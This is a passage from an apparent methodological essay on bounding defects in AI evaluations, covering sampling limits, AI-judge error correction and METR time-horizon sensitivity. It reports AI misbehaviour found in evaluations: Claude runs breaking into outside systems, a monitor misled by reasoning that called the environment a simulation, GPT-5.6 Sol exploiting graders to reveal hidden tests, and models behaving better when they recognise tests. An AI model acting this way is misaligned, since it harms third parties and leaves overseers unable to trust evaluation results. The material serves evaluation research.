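The worst-case range [p − L, p + L] depends on L, the largest share of records that could be wrong. When the logs don't show which runs used the faulty code, evaluators can get L by reading a random sample of runs. Below, a run counts as affected if the defect made its recorded verdict wrong.

### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose a share q of all runs is affected. A run picked at random is unaffected with probability 1 − q, so n random runs are all unaffected with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

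(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random runs read, none affected | 95% upper limit on the affected share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The total number of runs barely affects the limit. Three hundred clean runs give a limit of 1% whether the evaluation had 10,000 runs or ten million, although the true limit is a little lower when the sample is a large part of the total. If the recorded pass rate is 30%, a limit of 1% puts the correct rate between 29% and 31%. One affected run among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%.

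Evaluators can set a tighter bound with the same number of checks if they know whether the defect creates false passes or false failures. Suppose a pipeline recorded 2,000 passes in 10,000 runs, and the defect can only create false passes. A random sample of 300 from all the runs would include only about 60 passes, and if evaluators found no false passes, there could still be about 100 across all the runs, or one percentage point of the score. If they found none in a random sample of 300 passes, there could be only about 20, or 0.2 points, because the other 8,000 runs can't be affected.

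### Allowing for what the reader misses

These limits assume that the reader recognises every affected run in the sample. If the check has recall r, the reader recognises an affected run only with probability r. A clean sample then limits q × r, so the limit on q is the original limit divided by r. At 80% recall, 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1.25%.

Recall can be much lower than that. Mohl and colleagues measured 17% for one AI reviewer looking for broken tools, and at that recall the limit from 300 clean runs is almost 6%. If a defect leaves no trace in the transcripts, recall is zero, and reading them can't set a limit no matter how many are read.

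The 80% recall figure is an estimate. Suppose it comes from a test in which the reviewer caught 40 of 50 runs known to be affected. The 95% lower limit on recall is then about 68%, and using that instead of 80% raises the limit on affected runs to about 1.5%. Each limit can fail 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

### Repeated runs of the same task

A wrong answer key can affect every run of one task and no run of any other. If the evaluator picks 30 tasks and reads ten runs of each, or wants to make a claim about similar tasks outside the benchmark, ten runs spoiled by the same answer key are closer to one observation than to ten. This is not a problem if the evaluator draws individual runs at random from the whole set and wants to bound the bug's effect on that set only.

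In an engineering post on testing language models, the job-search company Indeed gives a formula for how repeated runs affect the precision of an average. It uses the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With k runs per task, n runs are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 300 clean runs from 30 tasks. The limits are approximate, because the formula describes averages and not clean samples.

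| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Indeed's estimates of ρ for results on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro range from about 0 to 0.9. For defects, ρ depends on the cause. A random network outage would put it near 0, and a faulty answer key near 1. Evaluators who don't know the cause are better off reading one run from each of many tasks than many runs from each of a few.

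For most purposes, Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole tasks at random and recalculates the result each time. It fails on a clean sample because every redraw is also clean, so the margin of error comes out as zero.

### Reading only the suspicious runs

Reading runs at random is inefficient when few are affected, so evaluators often use a keyword search or an AI reviewer to pick out suspicious runs first. Suppose this screen flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and people read all 500 and find 60 affected. At least 60 runs are affected, but there is no useful upper limit, because the screen may have missed any number of affected runs among the 9,500 that nobody read.

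Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs limits how many affected runs the screen could have missed. If 300 of the 9,500 unflagged runs are read and all are clean, at most about 1% of the 9,500, or about 94 runs, are affected. The screen caught 60 affected runs, so the total is between 60 and about 154, and the screen's recall is at least 39%.

The evaluator has now read 800 runs. If they had all been a random sample of the 10,000, they would probably have included about five affected runs, which gives an upper limit of about 131 affected runs in total. That is lower than the limit of 154 with the screen, but the evaluator could then repair only five runs, leaving up to 126 wrong verdicts in the data. With the screen, the evaluator can repair 60 runs and leave at most 94, so the corrected score is within one point of the right one. Reading 1,000 unflagged runs instead of 300 and finding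 them all clean would lower the limit on wrong verdicts left in the data from 94 to 28.

People checking the outputs also miss some affected runs. If they catch 80% of them, the limit for the unflagged runs rises from 94 to about 118, and the flagged runs probably contain about 15 more affected runs that they missed.

The same fix would have worked for OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. If reviewers had also read a random 60 of the 445 tasks that passed the filter and found none broken, they could have estimated that the filter missed at most about 20 broken tasks.

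### A check that can only lower scores

Some screens look for errors in only one direction. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on 233 tasks adapted from 22 benchmarks. A language model helped to grade 4,096 of the 9,218 runs, and pilot tests had shown that it sometimes gave credit for work the agent had not done. Fixed rules therefore flagged positive scores that had weak evidence behind them, using signs such as whether the agent had called a tool or written a file. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from another company, then read each flagged run and either kept the score or set it to zero.

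The rules flagged 182 runs, and the second model set the scores of 143 of them to zero. In 86 of the 143, the agent had repeated itself until it filled its context window. In 26, the grader had mistaken the reference answer in its marking guide for the agent's answer. The 12 models that ran on the researchers' own hardware accounted for 124 of the 143 corrections, and the 30 models accessed through companies' APIs accounted for the other 19.

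This audit can't find a false fail, because it never checks scores of zero and never raises a score. If the grader had wrongly failed as many runs as it wrongly passed, the original average would have been right and the audit would have made it worse. Rerunning only the failures creates the opposite bias. If the grader's only errors are scores that are too high, and the second model zeroes only scores that should be zero, the audited score is an upper limit on the correct one, since the rules may have missed other cases.

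Liu and colleagues also had experts score 100 of the 4,096 runs, chosen to cover the range of original scores, task types and model types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference from the experts' scores was 0.098 before the audit and 0.049 after it. This is better evidence than the audit alone, because the experts could disagree in either direction. But the improvement across all 4,096 runs must be smaller, because the audit changed 143 scores by at most one point each, which can reduce the average error by no more than 0.035. The 100 runs must have included more than their share of corrected ones, by design or by chance.

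### Correcting for an AI judge's errors

With thousands of runs to check, evaluators may want to estimate the number of affected runs from an AI judge's flags without having people read them all. They then have to correct for both misses and false alarms. The judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall. Its specificity is the share of unaffected runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true affected share is θ, the share of runs flagged is

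f = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated share of affected runs is then 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. In 1,000 runs, 40 would be affected, and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 unaffected runs, so most of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

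When affected runs are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. It drops to 1.4% if the specificity is 93% and rises to 6.5% if it is 97%. Changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% only moves the estimate to 4.6% or 3.5%. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs known to be unaffected. These runs should resemble the ones under investigation, since a judge that works well on short transcripts may raise many more false alarms on long ones.

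### When the judge's error rates are uncertain

Evaluators may be confident only that a judge reaches certain minimum standards. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what can be concluded in that case. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, the affected share lies in the range

[(f + b − 1) / b, f / a]

cut off at 0 and 1. The upper end assumes that every flag is correct and that the judge misses as many affected runs as a allows. The lower end assumes that the judge misses nothing and raises as many false alarms as b allows. For a judge that flags 8% of runs, with minimums of 80% and 95%, the range is 3.2% to 10%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 4% is inside it, but near the bottom. If the judge does better than its minimum specificity, the affected share could be more than twice as high. For yes-or-no flags, no narrower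 range follows from these facts alone.

The minimums have to come from outside the judge's own results. Asking several models, or one model several times, may not reveal how often they are wrong. An older statistical method estimates raters' error rates from their disagreements, but it usually assumes that, for a given true answer, the raters make their mistakes independently. Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for language models, which share training data and are sometimes trained on each other's outputs. For example, three models might all flag a run because it is long, whether or not the bug affected it.

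Chen and colleagues prove that, without outside evidence that the models respond differently to affected and unaffected runs, any set of flags is compatible with any affected share from 0% to 100%. More data doesn't narrow this range. Any method that always gives an interval, and is valid at the 95% level without such evidence, must return the full range at least 90% of the time.

Agreement between models can bound the share of affected runs once people have checked a random sample of the runs on which the models agree. Suppose all three models flag 2% of the runs, and the sample establishes that at least 90% of those are truly affected. Then at least 1.8% of all runs are affected. If no model flags 90% of the runs, and a sample establishes that at least 99% of those are clean, then at most 10.9% of all runs are affected, even if all of the other 10% are. Evaluators should also record which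 model flagged each run, so that they can take each model's accuracy into account. When three models were used to label toxic text, doing this roughly halved the width of the range compared with counting votes.

### Combining AI flags with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's flags directly, without assuming that error rates measured elsewhere still apply. The judge reviews every run, and people also label a random sample of the same runs. The estimate is

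judge's flag rate on all runs + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for an affected run and 0 for any other. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 runs, and people label a random 500. They find 20 affected. The judge flagged 16 of those 20 and also 24 of the other 480, so its flag rate in the sample is 8% and the true rate is 4%. The correction is minus four points, and the estimate is 4%.

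The 95% margin on this estimate is about 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone also give 4%, but with a margin of 1.7 points, so adding the judge made the estimate less precise. The judge was wrong in 28 of the 500 runs, while only 20 were affected, so its errors add more variation than its correct flags remove. With five false alarms instead of 24, the margin would be about 1.2 points. A refined version of the method weights the judge's flags by how useful they are. In this example the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 1.4 points.

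The method assumes the human labels are correct, and it needs a random sample, so labels collected only from flagged runs are not enough. Like the bootstrap, it gives a margin of zero if people and the judge agree on every run in a sample of 300, although the judge could still be wrong in up to 1% of runs.

### Anthropic's search for runs with internet access

Reading a sample of runs can reveal little about runs missing from the list it was drawn from. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its cybersecurity evaluations for runs that had reached the open internet. The evaluations were supposed to be sealed off, but a configuration error had left some connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs, in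 which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems.

The list of runs was incomplete. An AI agent that helped search for the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect reading of all 141,006 listed runs would not have found it. A random sample of them would have missed it too, because a sample supports conclusions only about the list it comes from.

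Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments and subagents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

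Finding four out of four known cases is weak evidence of high recall. A search with recall r finds all four with probability r^4, which is 5% when r is about 47%. The result therefore shows only that recall is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence, even if the four cases were independent of each other and of the search. They were not, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the second search. Counting runs instead of incidents would give seven out of seven and raise the lower bound to 65%, but four of those runs attempted the same evaluation and attacked the same target.

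The first stage is easier to trust than the AI reviewer. A run that contacted an outside system would normally have an address somewhere in its transcript, so a scan for addresses probably misses few such runs. An AI reviewer is easier to mislead. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the transcript of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them. Anthropic used a different reviewer in the search, but a reviewer that reads the same kind of reasoning could make the same mistake.

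Random sampling would be of little use for events this rare. A random 300 of the original 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six runs that Anthropic found. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the incidents it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If that sample had been a random tenth of the runs, it would have missed all six about half the time. If someone read a million of the 472 million transcripts that the second search did not pass on, and found nothing, about 1,400 cases could still remain among the rest.

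Six wrong verdicts in 141,006 runs hardly matter for a benchmark score, because they would change it by less than 0.01 points. When even a single case is serious, evaluators have to search every run, and their confidence depends on how complete the list is and on the recall of the search. The same applies to METR (2026), which reports that an initial scan of METR's own evaluations has produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR promises a more detailed update.

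Evaluators can measure a search's recall by planting test cases among the transcripts without telling the search's designers what the cases look like. If the search finds all of them, 14 cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, and 59 are enough to show that it is at least 95%. The cases have to differ from one another in the ways real incidents might, because 59 copies of one incident amount to a single test.

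## Does the conclusion survive a different treatment of the defect?

Bounds and samples usually leave evaluators with a range of possible scores. Evaluators still have to decide whether to count the doubtful runs as failures, count them as passes, or exclude them. Sensitivity analysis means computing the result under each reasonable treatment to see whether the conclusion changes. The shift in score needed to change a conclusion can be as small as half a point or more than ten points.

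### Tipping points

The tipping point is the number of wrong verdicts it would take to change the conclusion. Model A, from the earlier examples, passed 120 of its 400 runs. Suppose its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 140 runs. The conclusion that model A falls short is wrong only if the pipeline recorded at least 20 false fails, or more if it also recorded false passes.

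The known defect could have affected 30 runs, but only 12 of those were failures. Even if all 12 should have passed, model A would have 132 passes, so the conclusion that it has not reached the threshold stands without anyone reading a transcript. Unknown defects would have to account for another eight false fails to change the answer. To check the opposite conclusion, that a model has reached a threshold, the evaluator would instead count the recorded passes among the runs the defect could have affected.

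When the reach is larger than the tipping point, expressing the tipping point as a rate helps. Suppose a network outage stopped 50 of the 400 runs, the pipeline counted all 50 as failures, and model A passed 120 of the other 350, or 34%. The conclusion changes if the model would have passed at least 20 of the 50, or 40%. If the outage affected runs at random, the chance of that is about one in four, so the evaluator should repeat those 50 runs before relying on the conclusion.

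The tipping point also depends on what the conclusion is. The developer might allow for chance by requiring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to stay below 35%. With 120 passes in 400 independent runs, the upper end is 34.5%. With 122 passes, it is just over 35%, so two false fails are enough to change this stricter conclusion, and the defect could have caused 12.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

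One wrong verdict changes a pass count by exactly one. METR's time horizon depends on the verdicts less directly, because METR fits a curve to them first. Its suite has about 230 software tasks, each with a measured or estimated time that a skilled person would need. In a note on its modelling choices, METR gives the assumed probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

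METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours with a slope of 1 and about one hour and 11 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

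The program fits h and β to the recorded successes and failures by maximising a weighted log-likelihood. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so that a large family doesn't dominate the result.

### The penalty term

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program maximised something slightly different for each model:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

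with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians use such terms, known as regularization, to stop a fit from following noise too closely. Here it made every curve a little too shallow.

The effect on the horizon depends on where most of the tasks lie. Suppose the data fix a strong model's success rate at 80% on two-hour tasks. Lowering the slope from 0.75 to 0.70 makes the curve fall more slowly, which moves the 50% point from 12.7 hours to 14.5. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of two-hour tasks, the 50% point lies among shorter tasks, and the same change moves it down from 19 minutes to 17.

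METR found that the penalty had tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which made progress between them look faster than it was. The penalty had also generally lowered the 80% horizons. Correcting the fault reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The penalty is still in the code, but METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. METR could recalculate the horizons from the stored verdicts because the fault was in the analysis code.

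### Other reasonable curves

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter as much. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes its width to the small number of very long tasks that could separate one strong model from another.

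The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures have a large influence on the fit, because a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which raises the 50% horizon.

METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but it can fall when a model improves on hard tasks. METR (2026) explains that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately.

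Worst-case bounds depend on the assumption that turning a failure into a pass always raises the score. That may not hold for METR's standard curve, so counting all the doubtful runs as failures and then all as passes could miss the highest or lowest possible score. An evaluator would also have to try counting some as failures and others as passes.

Fixing the slope in advance removes the problem. The best-fitting h is then the value at which the curve predicts the same weighted number of successes as was recorded. The predicted number rises with h, so every extra success lengthens the horizon, and the two calculations are true bounds again.

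The curve with a common slope for all models also had the lowest prediction error of those METR compared. METR measured this by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results for the missing family. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed the advantage on METR's public data, where the common slope beat separate slopes on all but one of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

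The other alternatives included a curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, curves with thicker tails, and smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. With these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

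### Removing the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them or their solutions in training. If so, some recorded passes would not be evidence of ability. METR therefore recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from the five machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite takes from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

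METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can influence the result. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to be cautious about defects. A grading error in four long tasks could move this horizon by hours, even though those tasks make up less than 2% of the suite.

### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's length as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third and three times the task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more have measured human times, according to METR's announcement of the current suite, version 1.1.

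The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. As a simple test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds more random error to the task lengths, recalculates the horizon, and repeats this many times at several levels of added error. It then fits a curve to the results:

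horizon with added error / recorded horizon = e^(g × λ)

Here λ is the amount of error added, as a multiple of the error already in the data, and g is the best-fitting growth rate. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of what the horizon would be if the data contained no error. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was seven hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the recorded figure.

The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the curve into a region with no data. When METR ran simulations that added as much error as the data already contained, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

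| Treatment | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve after the March correction | 11h 59m |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9h |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| SIMEX correction | 7h 38m |
| SIMEX correction and a common slope | 7h 51m |
| SIMEX correction and private tasks only | 5h 20m |
| SIMEX correction, private tasks only and a common slope | 5h 36m |

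Every treatment in the table supports a claim that the horizon is longer than four hours, but only the first two support a claim that it is longer than eight. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the confidence interval, but combined changes have a larger effect than single ones. With private tasks, the SIMEX correction and a curve capped at 99.5%, the horizon is five hours and nine minutes, slightly below the interval's lower end. Evaluators who vary one assumption at a time can miss such cases.

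### Horizons and doubling times

The main conclusion people draw from METR's chart is about how long the best models' horizon takes to double. This doubling time can be more robust than any single horizon. If every human time were too short by the same factor, correcting the error would multiply every model's horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect both quantities. METR averages the times of successful human attempts, which ignores failed attempts and the uncertainty from having only a few people per task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

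The horizons moved much more. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the reanalysis did not find an error that large in METR's times.

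Adjusting for failed attempts raises horizons, but METR's SIMEX correction lowers them for the strongest models. METR's note did not account for human failures. Applying either correction alone could therefore move a horizon further from its true value.

ErnestScribbler names one bias that could not be tested with the available data. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the error no longer cancels out. Suppose tasks recorded as one hour and eight hours would take the same person one hour and ten hours, with the same pattern at other lengths. Horizons would then be growing faster than recorded, with a doubling time of about 118 days instead of 131.

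The choice of tasks has already changed the trend by more than 10%. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. It mostly changed or removed tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily pass without doing the work. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

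These changes do not measure the effect of the repairs alone, because METR also added tasks, reran the models and switched test software. It attributes only a small share of the change to the software. The new horizons generally fall inside the old confidence intervals, but METR points out that those intervals cover how much results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new suites share 155 tasks, so their results should agree more closely than the intervals suggest.

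Nguyen and Fithian offer a possible reason why early models' horizons are so unstable. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI models is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. A small improvement is therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, but a much larger one is needed to raise it from 30 minutes to five hours. The same flatness would magnify the effect of a defect, since a small error in the success rate could move the horizon a long way.

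A change of method may overturn a forecast of future horizons without overturning a conclusion about how fast horizons have grown so far. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models fit about equally well and agree about the past, but they disagree strongly about future horizons.

### When the tested model exploits a defect

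Some of METR's earlier results were not very sensitive to the treatment of faulty runs. In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. Excluding spurious failures (those not caused by the model's lack of ability) raised the estimate by 18%, to two hours and 41 minutes. That change is small compared with the confidence interval, which ran from about one hour to almost five. The higher figure is not an upper bound, because it excludes the spurious failures rather than counting them as successes.

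The treatment matters much more when a model finds a fault and uses it to pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

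METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs introduced the usual bias from dropping runs and also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time human work. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore depend almost entirely on how the curve extends beyond the data.

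Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task as instructed. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. The figure could also be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time-horizon result could not have supported that conclusion, which requires an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

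### Why a bound may not carry over to the next model

A network outage stops runs whatever the model does, but an exploitable fault in a grader affects the score only if a model finds and uses it. The fault's measured effect on one model therefore also depends on that model's skill and its tendency to cheat.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which have graders that a model could fool. Reviewers read every transcript from an older model, run once on each task, and find that it exploited one grader, so its score is at most one point too high. A newer model might exploit all ten and inflate its score by as much as ten points. The one-point bound therefore applies only to the older model's runs. CAISI's finding that cheating produced only a small share of passes in its SWE-bench Verified runs has the same limitation.

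A bound based on the number of exposed tasks stays valid for longer. If only ten graders are vulnerable, no model can gain more than ten points from them. But a more capable model may find a weakness that the evaluators overlooked.

Greater capability doesn't always lead to more cheating. The startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives much higher rates for two other models, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

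These rates come from a small set of scenarios and might not hold on METR's tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who changes the prompt should therefore check for exploitation again, even if the model is the same.

When METR evaluates a model, language models, keyword searches and people flag runs for possible cheating. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November capability update, has a separate section on robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

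Even when no model cheats, a bound measured on one model may not hold for another. Tests that reject every correct solution lower a weak model's score only slightly, because it would have failed most of those tasks anyway. An evaluator who measured the effect only on that model could wrongly conclude that the fault was harmless for stronger ones.

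## When does a bound support a claim about safety or capability?

A bound supports a claim if the claim holds at every score in the range, after allowing for chance. The same range can settle one claim but not another, because some claims depend on the top of the range and others on the bottom.

### Which defects threaten which claims

A rule-out claim is a claim that a model lacks a capability or stays below a danger threshold. False fails can undermine it by making the model look weaker than it is, so the evaluator needs an upper bound on the correct score. False passes can't overturn the claim, since removing them only lowers the score.

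A claim that a model can do something depends instead on the bottom of the range, and false passes threaten it. If the claim is only that the model can sometimes solve a particular task, one human-verified success is enough, however many faults the rest of the pipeline has.

A claim that one model is better or safer than another depends on the difference between their scores, so the defects that can undermine it are those that affect the two scores unequally.

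Other safety claims are about how rarely a model misbehaves. For these claims, the dangerous error is failing to detect misbehavior. Better reviewers could correct that error from the same transcripts, but not the effect of a fault that changed how the model interpreted its situation.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in all four incidents where Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the instructions had wrongly stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. The break-ins are easy to count once these runs are found, but the count doesn't show how often Claude would attack a system it had correctly identified as real. Measuring that would require new runs with accurate instructions.

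A fault can also make a model look too well behaved. A leftover test file or an implausible error message might reveal to the model that it is being tested, and it might then behave better than in ordinary use. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected that such a model could fairly easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. Even a perfect reviewer would find no misconduct in transcripts where the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

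### A 20% danger threshold

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model passes 12% of 1,000 runs, and the evaluator then discovers a bug that could have caused false fails. If the failed runs that the bug could have affected make up 5% of all runs, the correct score is at most 17%, and the developer can still claim that the model is below the threshold. If they make up 10%, the correct score could be as high as 22%, so the results no longer support that claim.

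A claim about the model's general success rate also has to allow for chance, so the table adds the usual 95% margin for independent runs.

| Failures in the bug's reach | Ceiling for these runs | Ceiling with margin, 400 runs | Ceiling with margin, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| 5% of runs | 17% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| 10% of runs | 22% | 26.1% | 24.6% |

With 400 runs, the claim fails even if only 5% of them are in doubt. Keeping the upper bound below 20% requires about 600 independent runs, or more if many runs repeat the same tasks.

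A ceiling of 22% does not show that the model is dangerous. In the 1,000 runs, the model reaches the threshold only if at least 80 of the 100 doubtful failures should have been passes. The evaluator can restore the claim by showing that enough of the doubtful failures were genuine. If 44 were genuine, at most 56 should have been passes, and the ceiling drops to 17.6%, or just under 20% with the margin added.

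Doubtful failures don't weaken a claim that the model can complete at least 10% of the tasks. But if another bug could have created 30 of the 120 passes, the lower bound on the completion rate is 9%, and the evaluator can no longer make the claim.

A reliable upper bound on the score doesn't show whether 20% is the right threshold. A model might do real damage with skills that the tasks don't test, or pass many tasks and still be useless to an attacker.

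### METR's ceiling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had to argue from the runs to a ceiling, and then from the ceiling to a level of risk. It considered two dangers, that AI systems might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and that they might acquire resources and keep themselves running while evading shutdown. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to become capable of either within six months if progress stayed on trend.

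| Step in the argument | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard estimate, with cheating counted as failure | 2h 42m |
| Same, without seven broken tasks | 3h 28m |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3h 50m |
| Cheating counted as success, without the broken tasks | about 5h 15m |
| Upper projection for April 2026 | 13h 25m |
| Ceiling used for the risk argument | 20h |

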